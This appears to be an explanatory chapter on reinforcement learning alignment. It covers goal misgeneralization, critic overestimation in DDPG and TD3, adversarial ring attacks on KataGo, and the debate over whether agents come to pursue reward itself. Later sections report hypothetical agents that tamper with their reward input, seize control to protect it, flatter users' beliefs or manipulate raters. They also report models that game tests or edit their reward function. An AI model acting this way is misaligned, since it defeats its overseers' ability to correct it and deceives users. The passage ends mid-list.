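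The choices are still fairly consistent, though nothing in training required them to be. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, most of them on one object first and then on another. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, then modelled its choices with the formula used for people's preferences between clips, replacing each clip's total reward with a score for each object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

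In these mazes shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of the original result, so neither pattern is a general rule. The agents also remained attracted to features of the first object after training on the second. A model based on both training stages predicted the agents' preferences better than one based only on the last. The order of the stages made a real but fairly small difference. Like most of the follow-ups to Langosco and colleagues, the study analysed the agents' behaviour, not their critics' predictions, and it trained each agent with a single seed.

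The fault also occurs when the training rewards show which goal is intended, so underspecification can't be the whole explanation. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a grid where apples gave a reward of 1, colliding with a monster gave a reward of -1, and shields gave protection but no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were present for nearly all of each one. In 200-step tests, the agent kept gathering shields after it had destroyed the monsters and so collected fewer apples, even though only apples had earned it rewards in training. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters and didn't have the fault.

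Langosco and colleagues saw something similar when they spread the cheese's position over a growing region in the upper right of the maze, so that the corner was no longer a reliable guide. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In both cases the wrong policy lost some reward in training, but too little to make the agent abandon it.

### Training on the levels where the agent falls short

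Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, formalized this last point as a theorem and tested a way to mitigate the problem. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and only one training level in 1,000 separates the coin from the wall. A policy that ignores the coin then loses at most 0.001 in average return. Training rarely gets that close to the best possible policy, so it can easily stop at one with the wrong goal. In general, if the share of separating levels is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the best return, some policy that pursues the proxy on every level performs well enough to be an acceptable result of training. The theorem establishes that such a policy exists, but not how often training will find it.

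The alternative is to choose levels by *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent actually gets:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary looks for the levels where the agent's regret is largest. An agent that ignores the coin has no regret on ordinary levels and high regret on the rare ones, so the adversary keeps showing it the rare ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also earns within ε of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels. The proof assumes that the adversary finds the worst levels exactly, but the guarantee weakens only gradually if the search is imperfect.

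The experiments used PPO agents in three grid mazes. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In another, it was usually on a dish. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. The share of training levels that separated the real goal from the proxy ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with comparison runs in which none or all of them did. All the test levels separated the two goals.

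With levels drawn at random, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the goal. In the dish maze, 1% was enough. The amount of variety an agent needs therefore depends on the game, and the 2% from CoinRun doesn't apply to every game.

Two methods approximated the adversary. The simpler one stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and trained only on those. The other, ACCEL, also made small random edits to the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner maze, every regret-based method led to the right behaviour when 1% of levels were separating, whereas random sampling needed 10%. When ACCEL had the exact regret for each level, it did well in all three mazes at every share of separating levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

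Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible return on a level. The researchers could work this out for these small mazes, but designers of a realistic task usually can't. The practical substitute is the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling. An agent seldom gets a high return in a maze with few chests, so its highest return there stays low and its estimated regret is small. The adversary therefore doesn't choose the levels the agent needs to train on.

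The method also assumes that the reward function is correct on the rare levels, which designers are the least likely to have checked. If no training level separates the goal from the proxy, the adversary cannot select one. ACCEL could still succeed, but only if its random edits could create such a level.

When nothing in the training levels indicates whether the goal is the coin or the right-hand end, that information has to come from elsewhere. Armstrong and colleagues let their CoinRun agent observe levels with moved coins, without giving it any reward there. A proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI, which they used for most of this work, produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 further steps of training on the chosen candidate, compared with 200 million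 originally, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. With no human choice, an agent trained on the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%.

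## Choosing actions by the critic's score

The CoinRun agent's critic gave the end wall a high value, but the agent ran through the wall because, after training, its actor chose actions without using the critic. Other designs use the critic's score more directly. Some train the actor to output the action the critic scores highest, and others compare imagined plans by the critic's score before each move. Both methods favor high scores, and a score can be high because the action is good or because the critic has overrated it.

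### Two ways to maximize a critic

PPO uses the critic to rate actions the agent has actually taken. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) also relies on the critic's opinion of actions the agent has not tried. It dates from 2015 and suits robots and other systems whose actions are continuous quantities, such as a motor's torque. Its critic takes an action as well as a state and outputs Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the actor from then on. The actor outputs a single action, π(s), and training changes its weights φ (phi) in the direction

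average over s of [ ∇ₐQ(s, a) × ∇_φ π_φ(s) ], with a = π(s).

The first factor is the direction in which a small change to the action would raise the critic's output. The second converts that direction into a change in the actor's weights. The formula contains no reward, so rewards affect the actor only through the critic. TD3 and soft actor-critic (SAC), two widely used methods from 2018, also train the actor by adjusting it to increase the critic's output, although SAC adds a bonus for randomness.

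Suppose a is a steering correction, positive to the right and negative to the left. Its true value is 10 − a², so the best choice is to hold the wheel straight (a = 0). The critic has instead learned 10 − a² + 2a. Its error, 2a, is zero for going straight and averages to zero over equal corrections to the left and right. But the actor moves to the peak of the critic's output at a = 1, where the error is positive and the critic outputs 11 for a true value of 9.

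Model-based agents maximize the critic's score when they plan. In the corridor example, the coin gives a reward of 10, but the critic wrongly values square 2 at 12. An agent on square 3 that looks one step ahead scores a step left at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and a step right at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it goes left. From square 2, its best option is to go back to square 3. If the critic has stopped learning, the agent walks back and forth forever.

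Looking two steps ahead fixes this, because from square 3 the agent can now see the coin. On square 1, however, its highest-scoring plan is to wait one step and then move to square 2, which scores 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. After waiting, it plans again, chooses the same plan and never leaves, so the error still keeps the agent from the coin, but on a different square.

### Why the winner is usually overrated

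Suppose an agent compares 100 equally good plans and picks the one with the highest critic score. The critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Because the plans are equally good, the agent picks the one with the largest error, and its score exceeds its true value by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans, the average excess is about 3.9.

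This does no harm while the plans are equally good. When they differ, the agent can lose by choosing a worse one, but larger differences also make the critic's errors less likely to change which plan scores highest. If the plans' true worth has a standard deviation of 1, the same as the errors, half of the top-scoring plan's expected lead over an average plan is real. If true worth has a standard deviation of 3 and the errors stay the same, nine tenths of the lead is real.

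Rare but very large errors can undo this protection. In the table, true worth has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the last row, one plan in a thousand is of a kind the critic can't judge, and the critic's error on those plans has a standard deviation of 20.

| Critic's errors | Expected worth of the choice, 100 plans | Expected worth of the choice, 10,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.9 |
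| Standard deviation of 1 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| The same, with rare large errors | 1.7 | 0.1 |

A wider search still finds a better plan when the critic's errors are ordinary, though the critic scores that plan too high. If the critic makes rare but large errors, searching more widely makes the outcome worse. Among 10,000 plans, the critic makes large errors on about ten. One of those ten nearly always gets the highest score, and its true value is about average.

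A real critic's errors are seldom independent. Similar plans tend to get similar errors, so 10,000 variations on one plan give far fewer than 10,000 independent chances of a large error. An error that shifts every plan's score equally doesn't change which plan is chosen.

### Overestimation in DDPG and its remedy

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that climbing a critic leads to overestimation even when the actor moves in small steps. Take one actor and update it in two ways. Actor A follows the critic's gradient, and actor B follows the gradient of the true value, which nobody knows in practice. If the steps are small enough, the critic scores A at least as highly as B, while B is truly at least as good as A. Suppose also that the critic doesn't underrate B on average. Then

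critic's score for A ≥ critic's score for B ≥ true value of B ≥ true value of A.

The critic's score for A, the actor that training really produces, is therefore at or above the truth.

"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" reports an experiment that tested for this problem by training DDPG on two simulated walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the returns the actor actually received over 1,000 episodes. Bootstrapping makes the problem worse because the critic's overestimate for the next action becomes part of its training target for the current one.

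In another of their experiments, with a fixed actor, the critic's estimates settled at similar levels whether its training targets changed quickly or slowly. When the actor kept learning from the critic, quickly changing targets made the estimates diverge.

Their remedy, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two estimates in the target for both:

y = r + γ min( Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) ).

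Here a′ is the actor's action in the next state, s′, plus a little random noise. The noise smooths out narrow peaks in the critics' output, which an actor might otherwise exploit. TD3 also updates the actor half as often as the critics, so that the critics' errors can shrink before each actor update.

Taking the minimum helps because the target overrates an action only if both critics do. Among the 100 equally good plans, choosing by the lower of two independent scores would cut the expected overestimate from 2.5 to about 1.4. The minimum also tends to underestimate, which *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) set out to correct. Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimates much less harmful than overestimates, since the actor avoids underrated actions and the error doesn't spread. But underestimates are harder to correct, as in the corridor.

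They tested the full method and a version without the two-critic minimum on four simulated robots, with ten runs of a million steps each.

| Robot | Average return, TD3 | Average return without the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

Taking the lower of the two critics' scores made a large difference on three robots but no meaningful difference on HalfCheetah, so how much overestimation hurts depends on the task. TD3 is still in use, and the 2025 thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* builds on it.

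Using two critics provides little protection against a mistake they share. TD3's critics learn from the same stored experience, and Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the critics aren't fully independent. If both critics had learned on CoinRun's levels that reward lies at the end wall, the lower of their two scores at the wall would still be high.

### A Go program's blind spots

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. Its network has a policy output (the actor) that suggests moves and a value output (the critic) that estimates the chance of winning. Its planner is a tree search that uses both outputs to explore what might follow each move. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches. KataGo learns by playing against itself, training the policy to imitate the search's choices and the value output to predict who wins.

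Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. It learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games when using 4,096 visits per move, although they estimate that it is much stronger than the best humans at that setting. With ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it.

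The error was in the critic. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value output put its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. An earlier attack had exploited the policy output by getting KataGo to pass too soon, but a simple rule against early passes stopped that attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the ring attack from the game records and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

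KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, attributes the weakness to a lack of data. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, and what the network learns from ordinary fights between groups carries over poorly to rings. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggests that the network counts a group's liberties, the empty points next to it, by passing numbers from stone to stone. This shortcut would work more than 99.9% of the time, so the network would have little pressure to learn a better method. On a ring, though, a number could travel around and return to the stone where it started.

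In December 2022 KataGo's training began to include a small share of games that started from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it regained much of its success after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and tried a stronger defence, in which KataGo and an attacker trained against each other for nine rounds.

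| KataGo version | Visits per move | Newly trained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds against attackers | 65,536 | 42% |

Another new attacker beat the version from the nine-round defence in 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. Nearly all of these attackers still used rings, with variations that people find easy to handle. The "gift" attack was an exception, and it beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games at 512 visits. It relies on a rule that almost never matters, the one against repeating positions. KataGo's developer found that changing this rule didn't change the network's predictions in the critical positions.

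Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type used in language models, and rings still beat it. *Adversarial policies in Go* rates that program just short of superhuman. *ResTNet* (2024) reports better results from a mixture of the two types, which cut a ring attacker's success from 70.44% to 23.91%. Defences have often stopped an existing attacker and then failed against a newly trained one, so tests against new attackers matter more. KataGo's strongest network is now a transformer, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, but Tseng and colleagues' result suggests that the change won't be enough by itself to remove the weakness.

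These experiments show that a critic can be excellent on average and still make enormous errors that a trained opponent can find with modest compute. KataGo's own search, by contrast, made it harder to beat, because it replaces the critic's guess about a position with estimates for later positions, where the danger is easier to see. KataGo can rely on this search because the rules of Go determine exactly what each move leads to. An agent planning in the physical world has to use learned predictions, which also have errors.

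### LeCun's fixed cost and trainable critic

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, proposed a general design for intelligent machines in which the critic has a central role in planning. Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, expresses everything as costs to minimize, so a low cost corresponds to a high reward or value. The design has four parts that matter here:

- The *intrinsic cost* is a fixed rule that measures the agent's present "discomfort". It does the job of the reward function.
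- The *trainable critic* learns to predict future intrinsic cost from a memory of past states and their costs.
- The *world model* predicts the next state from the present state and an action.
- The *actor* looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.

In symbols, the actor chooses a₀, a₁, …, a_T₋₁ to minimize

C(s₀) + C(s₁) + … + C(s_T), where sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ).

C combines the intrinsic cost with the critic's prediction, and Pred is the world model. The agent carries out the first action or first few actions, then plans again. Because the cost modules are differentiable, the actor can improve a plan by gradient descent, using the gradient of the critic's output much as DDPG does. LeCun also describes a faster mode in which a policy network trained on the planner's solutions acts without planning.

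LeCun's position paper from the same year, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, argues that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Its examples of built-in drives include hunger, pain, curiosity and pleasure at the joy of nearby humans. Making the cost immutable stops it from drifting but also stops its designers from correcting it, and the critic's predictions can still be inaccurate.

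### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that an agent built this way would probably not be kind or controllable. The argument runs as follows:

1. The intrinsic cost shapes what the agent tries to bring about, as LeCun's paper also holds.
2. Drives such as hunger, pain and curiosity give a capable planner reasons to take control of its situation. For example, if an agent wants a full battery and predicts that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own supply.
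3. Removing these drives doesn't solve the problem. The agent may need curiosity in order to learn, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives.
4. The agent therefore needs some drive that favours human welfare or human control, and nobody knows how to write one.
5. If designers train a network to supply that drive, both the network and the critic must judge unfamiliar situations correctly, while the agent's own planning seeks out the cases they get wrong.

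LeCun's paper has only a few phrases on the social drives, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In his version, people label video frames for things like joy, praise and pain, and a network learns to predict the labels. The designers then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

Both the frozen network and the critic can generalize badly. The frozen network might give an excellent score to people strapped to beds on a heroin drip who keep thanking the machine. An agent might also discover that films of happy people score well, then that certain odd textures in a film score even better. The critic can fail when an agent that can invent new technology considers plans unlike anything in its past. If the critic wrongly predicts an excellent score for one of these plans, the agent will tend to choose it.

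In a KataGo match, the opponent searches for the critic's errors. Byrnes worries that a planning agent would search for errors in its own critic. LeCun's actor could do this more easily than KataGo's attacker because it can follow the critic's gradient directly.

Some of the premises are less certain than others. The second and third depend on the agent planning well over long periods, which the simulated robots do not do. The fourth describes what was known in 2023 and doesn't show that the problem can't be solved. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, since people are sometimes kind, but he wants researchers to find it before they build the rest of the system. He made a similar objection in 2025 to a plan by David Silver and Richard Sutton. The fifth is the selection effect from the table, and its severity depends on how large the rare errors are. Byrnes illustrates it with imagined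 cases, not measurements.

Experience can correct the critic's errors, but perhaps not quickly enough. In DDPG, the actor tries actions that the critic overrates, and the critic then trains on the results. A planner may evaluate thousands of plans for each one it carries out, so it can find overrated plans faster than experience can correct their scores. Some plans would also do irreversible harm on the first attempt, before the critic could learn from the result.

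### Replies and a modified design

One commenter objected that LeCun's intrinsic cost receives the world model's internal description of a situation, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the first problem but not the second. It would also make labelling harder, because people couldn't read the descriptions they had to label, and a fixed cost would have to interpret descriptions that keep changing as the world model learns.

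Designers might instead penalize unfamiliar plans. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects that the obvious versions would also stop the agent from learning new things or doing research.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (Leventov, 2023) proposes adding an "Altruism Controller" to LeCun's design. This module would track how much of a plan's appeal comes from social drives and how much from other drives, such as those for power and resources, and learn what mix is normal in each context. For instance, a robot might reasonably choose how to move its arm based on saving battery power, but not how to plan its day around people. An unusual mix would trigger further planning at a higher level or a change to the actor's settings. The paper also proposes adding parts to the critic that score plans by human standards of ethics, science and reasoning.

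Leventov concedes that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, that people disagree about those standards, and that a network might not be able to learn them. A commenter couldn't see, even vaguely, what code would implement the idea. The controller would also be another learned evaluator that plans have to satisfy. Like TD3's second critic, it would help to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first critic's.

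### Does an agent search for its critic's mistakes?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argues that an agent needs an evaluator that can withstand search only if it tries to score every possible plan and take the best. In his view, such an agent wastes effort, because it looks for inputs that fool its evaluator and must then strengthen the evaluator against them. A more sensible agent would choose which plans to think about and never consider most of the ones that would fool it.

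The same reasoning applies to an actor that doesn't plan. Suppose an agent earns money for finishing tasks in training, and its critic would rate forged money as highly as earned money. If the agent never forged money in training, the critic's high score for forgery never influenced an update. The actor has learned to respond to considerations that came before reward, such as whether the task is finished, rather than to choose actions by predicting the critic's score.

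PPO's update rule supports Turner's argument, because the critic's values for unvisited states don't affect the training of a separate actor. The update rules of DDPG and TD3 support it less, because their actors follow the critic's slope towards actions the agent may never have tried. Fujimoto and colleagues measured the resulting overestimates. But these actors encounter only the critic's errors about actions close to their own, in states from stored experience, so the critic's value for forgery would still have no effect.

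Opponents answer that an actor can learn from a critic's mistake without searching for it. If the critic overrates blue diamonds during training, the actor learns to seek them. If a clever enough actor later finds a bucket of blue paint, it might paint ordinary diamonds blue. Turner's argument allows for this case, because the error affected training. But it narrows the worry from every mistake the critic could make to the ones training reinforced and how the actor extends them to new situations.

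The disagreement is sharper for planners because LeCun's actor is built to minimize the critic's output. No real planner can examine every plan, but opponents see no reason to expect it to skip the dangerous ones. A better world model helps it find good plans, but also bad plans that the critic scores well. Designers who could identify those bad plans in advance would already have solved much of the problem.

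KataGo's policy output steers its search towards familiar kinds of move. In games against itself it seldom built rings of stones, so it took a specially trained opponent to expose its error in judging them. Gradient descent on a plan doesn't stay close to familiar actions unless designers add something to keep it there. But KataGo plays better with more search, which gives designers a reason to use more of it.

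An actor that doesn't search can still have the problem if it learns from a search. KataGo's policy learns to imitate its search, and LeCun's fast policy network learns from the planner's solutions. If the planner chooses a plan because the critic overrated it, the actor trains on that plan and can then repeat the mistake without searching.

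## Whether training makes an agent pursue reward itself

A planner that ranks plans by a critic's score tends to do whatever the critic rates highly, and training pushes the critic to predict reward. It can seem to follow that a capable enough agent will want reward itself and will take over the machinery that produces it. Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether sufficiently intelligent agents inevitably find ways to shortcut their reward signal. Researchers still disagree about the answer, partly because "the agent maximizes reward" can mean several things:

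- **Training selects behaviour that earned reward.** Nobody disputes this.
- **The agent games its task**, as the CoastRunners boat did.
- **The agent wants the reward signal for its own sake.** It would choose reward without a finished task over a finished task without reward.

Suppose someone adds a switch to square 1 of the corridor that writes a 10 into the memory cell where the training program stores the reward. An agent that pursues the coin walks right even if it can predict what the switch does, whereas an agent that pursues reward flips the switch. The CoastRunners agent never had such a choice, so the boat's circling doesn't show which kind of goal the agent had.

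### Turner's argument

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) uses the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward to task completion, and argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce one. Turner's main example is a robot that puts trash in a bin while a person presses a button to deliver reward.

1. Reward acts on the training program. It helps to set how the actor's weights change, but nothing in the policy gradient tells the actor to value it.
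2. Each change strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. The robot was responding to trash when the reward came, so training strengthens its habits of recognizing trash, picking it up and binning it.
3. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. This gives it no motive to press the button, because training has never strengthened a choice made for the sake of reward.
4. The robot even has a motive to leave the button alone. Pressing it would strengthen button-pressing, and a robot that spent its days pressing a button would bin less trash.

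Turner argues that selecting agents that collect a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that pursue it, because training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without making that their aim.

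Turner also argues that mathematical proofs about learning algorithms don't show that training makes a real agent pursue reward. Some algorithms provably arrive at the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume that information about a large reward reaches every state, however remote. A real agent would soon destroy itself if it tried every action, so it will never learn about many of the rewards it could get.

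The answer about selection works only while the goal and the reward coincide. If the designers made a mistake in the reward, an agent that tracks reward gets more reward than one that tracks the goal, so training can favour it. Turner also concedes that a broad set of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because such thoughts could help with tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets.

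The third step fails if the robot hits the button by accident early in training, since the update would then strengthen button-pressing. Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) describes something similar in small PPO agents. Their reward depended on satisfying simulated needs, and an easy action reset those needs. The agents developed something like a drug habit, learning to take that action and no longer solving their task. Solving the task was the best policy under their reward, so they weren't maximizing reward.

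The researchers then used a search program to find a reward function that served the task better. When they retrained agents on this reward with a free reset action available, learning collapsed, and the agents did worse than agents rewarded only for the task.

In 2023, Turner added a note that limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't choose actions by comparing predicted outcomes.

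### Planners that ask where reward comes from

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who works on alignment, thinks this limit leaves out the agents that matter most. In his view, dangerous agents will predict the results of their actions and choose by expected future reward, and the better they predict, the more closely they'll maximize reward. He thinks people do this too, but badly. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that many clear-thinking people give up pleasure for things they care about more.

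Herd's argument has a gap, because training a critic to predict reward doesn't determine what a planner that uses the critic will pursue. A planner using the CoinRun critic, for example, would head for the end wall. It would pursue the reward signal only if the critic, or the agent's model of the world, represented the signal as the thing to predict.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that an advanced agent would identify what determines its reward. Cohen explains the argument in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen is consistent with its reward being either the number on the box or the number the camera sees.

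The argument's assumptions include these:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will pay for useful information.
- It doesn't start out far more confident in the box than in the camera.
- It can test the two explanations cheaply.
- Some course of action would give it lasting control over what the camera sees.

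The agent could run the test by holding a sheet of paper with another number on it in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, and the agent would conclude that the camera's input determines its reward. Its best plan would then be to control that input for as long as possible. Cohen expects this to include taking over the world, if the agent can, because people might otherwise interfere. An agent that values only reward would find even a tiny increase in the chance of full reward for a million years worth the effort.

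The test is more worthwhile the longer the agent will go on collecting reward. Suppose the agent gives the camera explanation a 10% chance of being right, running the test means giving up 1 unit of reward, and controlling the camera would add 0.5 per step. With 1,000 steps left, the expected gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50, so the agent runs the test. With five steps left, the expected gain is only 0.25, less than the 1 unit given up, so the agent doesn't run it.

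Cohen says the third assumption fails for a chess program, because "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler explanation of its reward than one involving a planet and a computer that simulates chess. The program would therefore have no reason to investigate. Cohen has also designed an agent for which the second assumption fails, but he doubts ordinary progress would produce one by accident.

Cohen and Turner assume different kinds of agent. Cohen's agent calculates which actions will bring the most reward and keeps updating its model of where reward comes from. Turner's robot acts on habits and aims that past training updates produced, and it may never calculate this. Their dispute is partly about which design people will build.

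The disagreement is also about how well training weeds out agents that don't maximize reward. In reply to the comparison with evolution, Cohen argues that evolution is slow and responds only to what has already happened. For example, sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have adapted people's behaviour to them. But a training program with a good model of the world could generate imaginary episodes with sperm banks and adjust the policy at once.

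This reply weakens the point that critics' errors about unvisited states don't affect training. An agent that has never touched its reward button could still train on imagined episodes in which it does. But the program would have to predict the reward in those episodes, and until someone runs a test like the one with the paper, the agent's experience fits both predictions.

### A drug the person has never taken

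People are the usual example of learners that know how to get a large reward and don't pursue it. Most people who have never taken heroin avoid it, although they believe it would affect their brain's reward system more strongly than almost anything else.

The comparison between brains and actor-critic agents rests largely on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In a typical experiment, a light comes on exactly three seconds before a hungry mouse gets a food pellet. If the pellet is worth 1 and discounting is ignored, the temporal-difference errors are:

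| Event | Before learning | After learning | After learning, if a pellet follows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light comes on | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Pellet arrives | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |

Dopamine release roughly follows this pattern. As the mouse learns, the response to the light grows and the response to the expected pellet disappears. When a pellet follows the light only half the time, the light and the pellet each produce about half the full response. Dopamine therefore resembles the error that trains the critic more than it resembles reward or value.

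The match is inexact. A mouse that has never received more than four pellets responds strongly to four, but a mouse that recently got ten responds to four only about 40% as strongly. Some dopamine neurons also fire in response to punishment. Most of the precise evidence comes from animals making short, simple predictions, so applying it to a person's decision about heroin is speculative.

Herd nevertheless proposes that human preferences are largely a critic's estimates. A commenter offered heroin as a counterexample, because the drug would excite his critic if he took it, yet he doesn't prefer it. He placed the preference in the actor, as a habit formed over a lifetime of the critic's feedback. He argued that his reward circuitry, separated from the rest of his brain, would lack information about what he values.

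Herd agrees that the actor controls much of what people do. But he thinks a person who considers taking heroin also imagines withdrawal and a ruined life, and the critic gives those outcomes a very low value. In his view, the critic directly controls what people do whenever they think ahead.

Part of the disagreement is about words. The strong response to heroin itself comes from the brain's counterpart of the reward function, which Barto calls the "fixed critic". The learned critic of someone who has never taken heroin can only predict from other experience, including what the person has heard about addiction. Its estimate can be low even though the reward would be high, so the preference against taking heroin may be in the critic as well as the actor. Which one determines the choice probably depends on whether the person is planning or acting out of habit.

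The heroin example supports Turner in one respect, since a learner can know that something would trigger a large reward without being drawn to it. But it doesn't refute Herd or Cohen, because an agent that wanted as much reward as possible over its whole life might also refuse heroin if addiction would greatly reduce its later reward. Some people do become addicted, and Turner accepts that people pursue reward to some extent. He guesses that most people, unless they were really hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure.

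### When the user's beliefs predict the rating better

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, a post from January 2026, works through a case in which an agent's critic moves closer to reward without any accident or tampering. The agent is an imaginary chatbot in which an actor proposes a reply, a world model predicts how the user will respond, and a critic scores the reply based on the world model's internal activity. If the score is high, the chatbot sends the reply. Otherwise, it looks for an alternative. A person rates how harmless, helpful and honest the sent replies are, and the critic learns to predict these ratings.

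The critic could learn to value honesty by checking whether a reply matches what the world model represents as true. The world model probably makes that comparison already, since false statements affect how people respond. But it also represents what the user believes, and probably compares the reply with that too. The critic can use either comparison, and the two are similarly complex.

Suppose a chatbot's user is mistaken on 10 of 100 questions and rates each answer +1 if it agrees with what they believe and −1 if it doesn't. A critic that predicts +1 for every honest answer is off by 2 on those ten questions, so its mean squared error on honest answers is 0.4. A critic that predicts the rating by comparing the answer with the user's beliefs has an error of 0. Training therefore favours the second critic, which may never assign any value to honesty, and the chatbot learns to say what the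 user thinks is true.

In the chain from the intended goal to the actor, this fault lies in the reward, because the ratings were wrong on ten questions. The critic has learned something that correlates with reward, but the chatbot doesn't yet pursue high ratings for their own sake. The post argues that further training could lead it to do so, because people make many kinds of predictable mistakes, and a critic that models the rating process predicts all of them. A chatbot with that critic might try to control the people who rate it if it became powerful enough.

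That last step is less certain because it depends on how many mistakes the training data contain and how hard the rating process is to model. A commenter noted that reward is a single number, which gives a critic much less to learn from than a world model gets from its inputs. Another replied that the rewards from a whole course of training can contain a lot of information. One possible remedy in the post is to stop training the critic before it learns to value reward.

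The chatbot is hypothetical, and its critic is trained from scratch. The post acknowledges that current language models have no separate world model, actor and critic of this kind, and that they are first trained to imitate human text.

### What language models already know about reward

In December 2025, Turner withdrew his argument that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen thoughts about reward until other aims have formed. He withdrew it because language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before reinforcement learning starts. A model may therefore think about its reward from the first task, and training can then strengthen that thought.

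Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022. Besides the withdrawn argument, he mentions that models may learn from their training data the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward, and act on it. He also thinks developers could easily make a model prioritize reward if they tried. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own.

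He also denies that cheating by language models refutes the original essay. A model that writes the expected answers into its program to pass a test is task gaming, meaning it does the task in an unintended way. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely, repeating what it has read about AIs, or treating reward as a means to something else.

As evidence, Turner cites a 2024 Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged a model towards changing its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, by Turner's count. This suggests that a model of that generation had little drive to tamper, even after training on easier kinds of cheating. The experiment doesn't show how models choose when they can raise their reward without tampering, and Turner says nobody has good data on that. A model that wanted reward might also leave its reward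 function alone because it didn't notice the opportunity or expected to be caught.

Turner set out what would prove him wrong. Someone would have to publish a result about a system that meets three conditions:

- It chooses a higher reward signal without task completion over task completion without a higher signal more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
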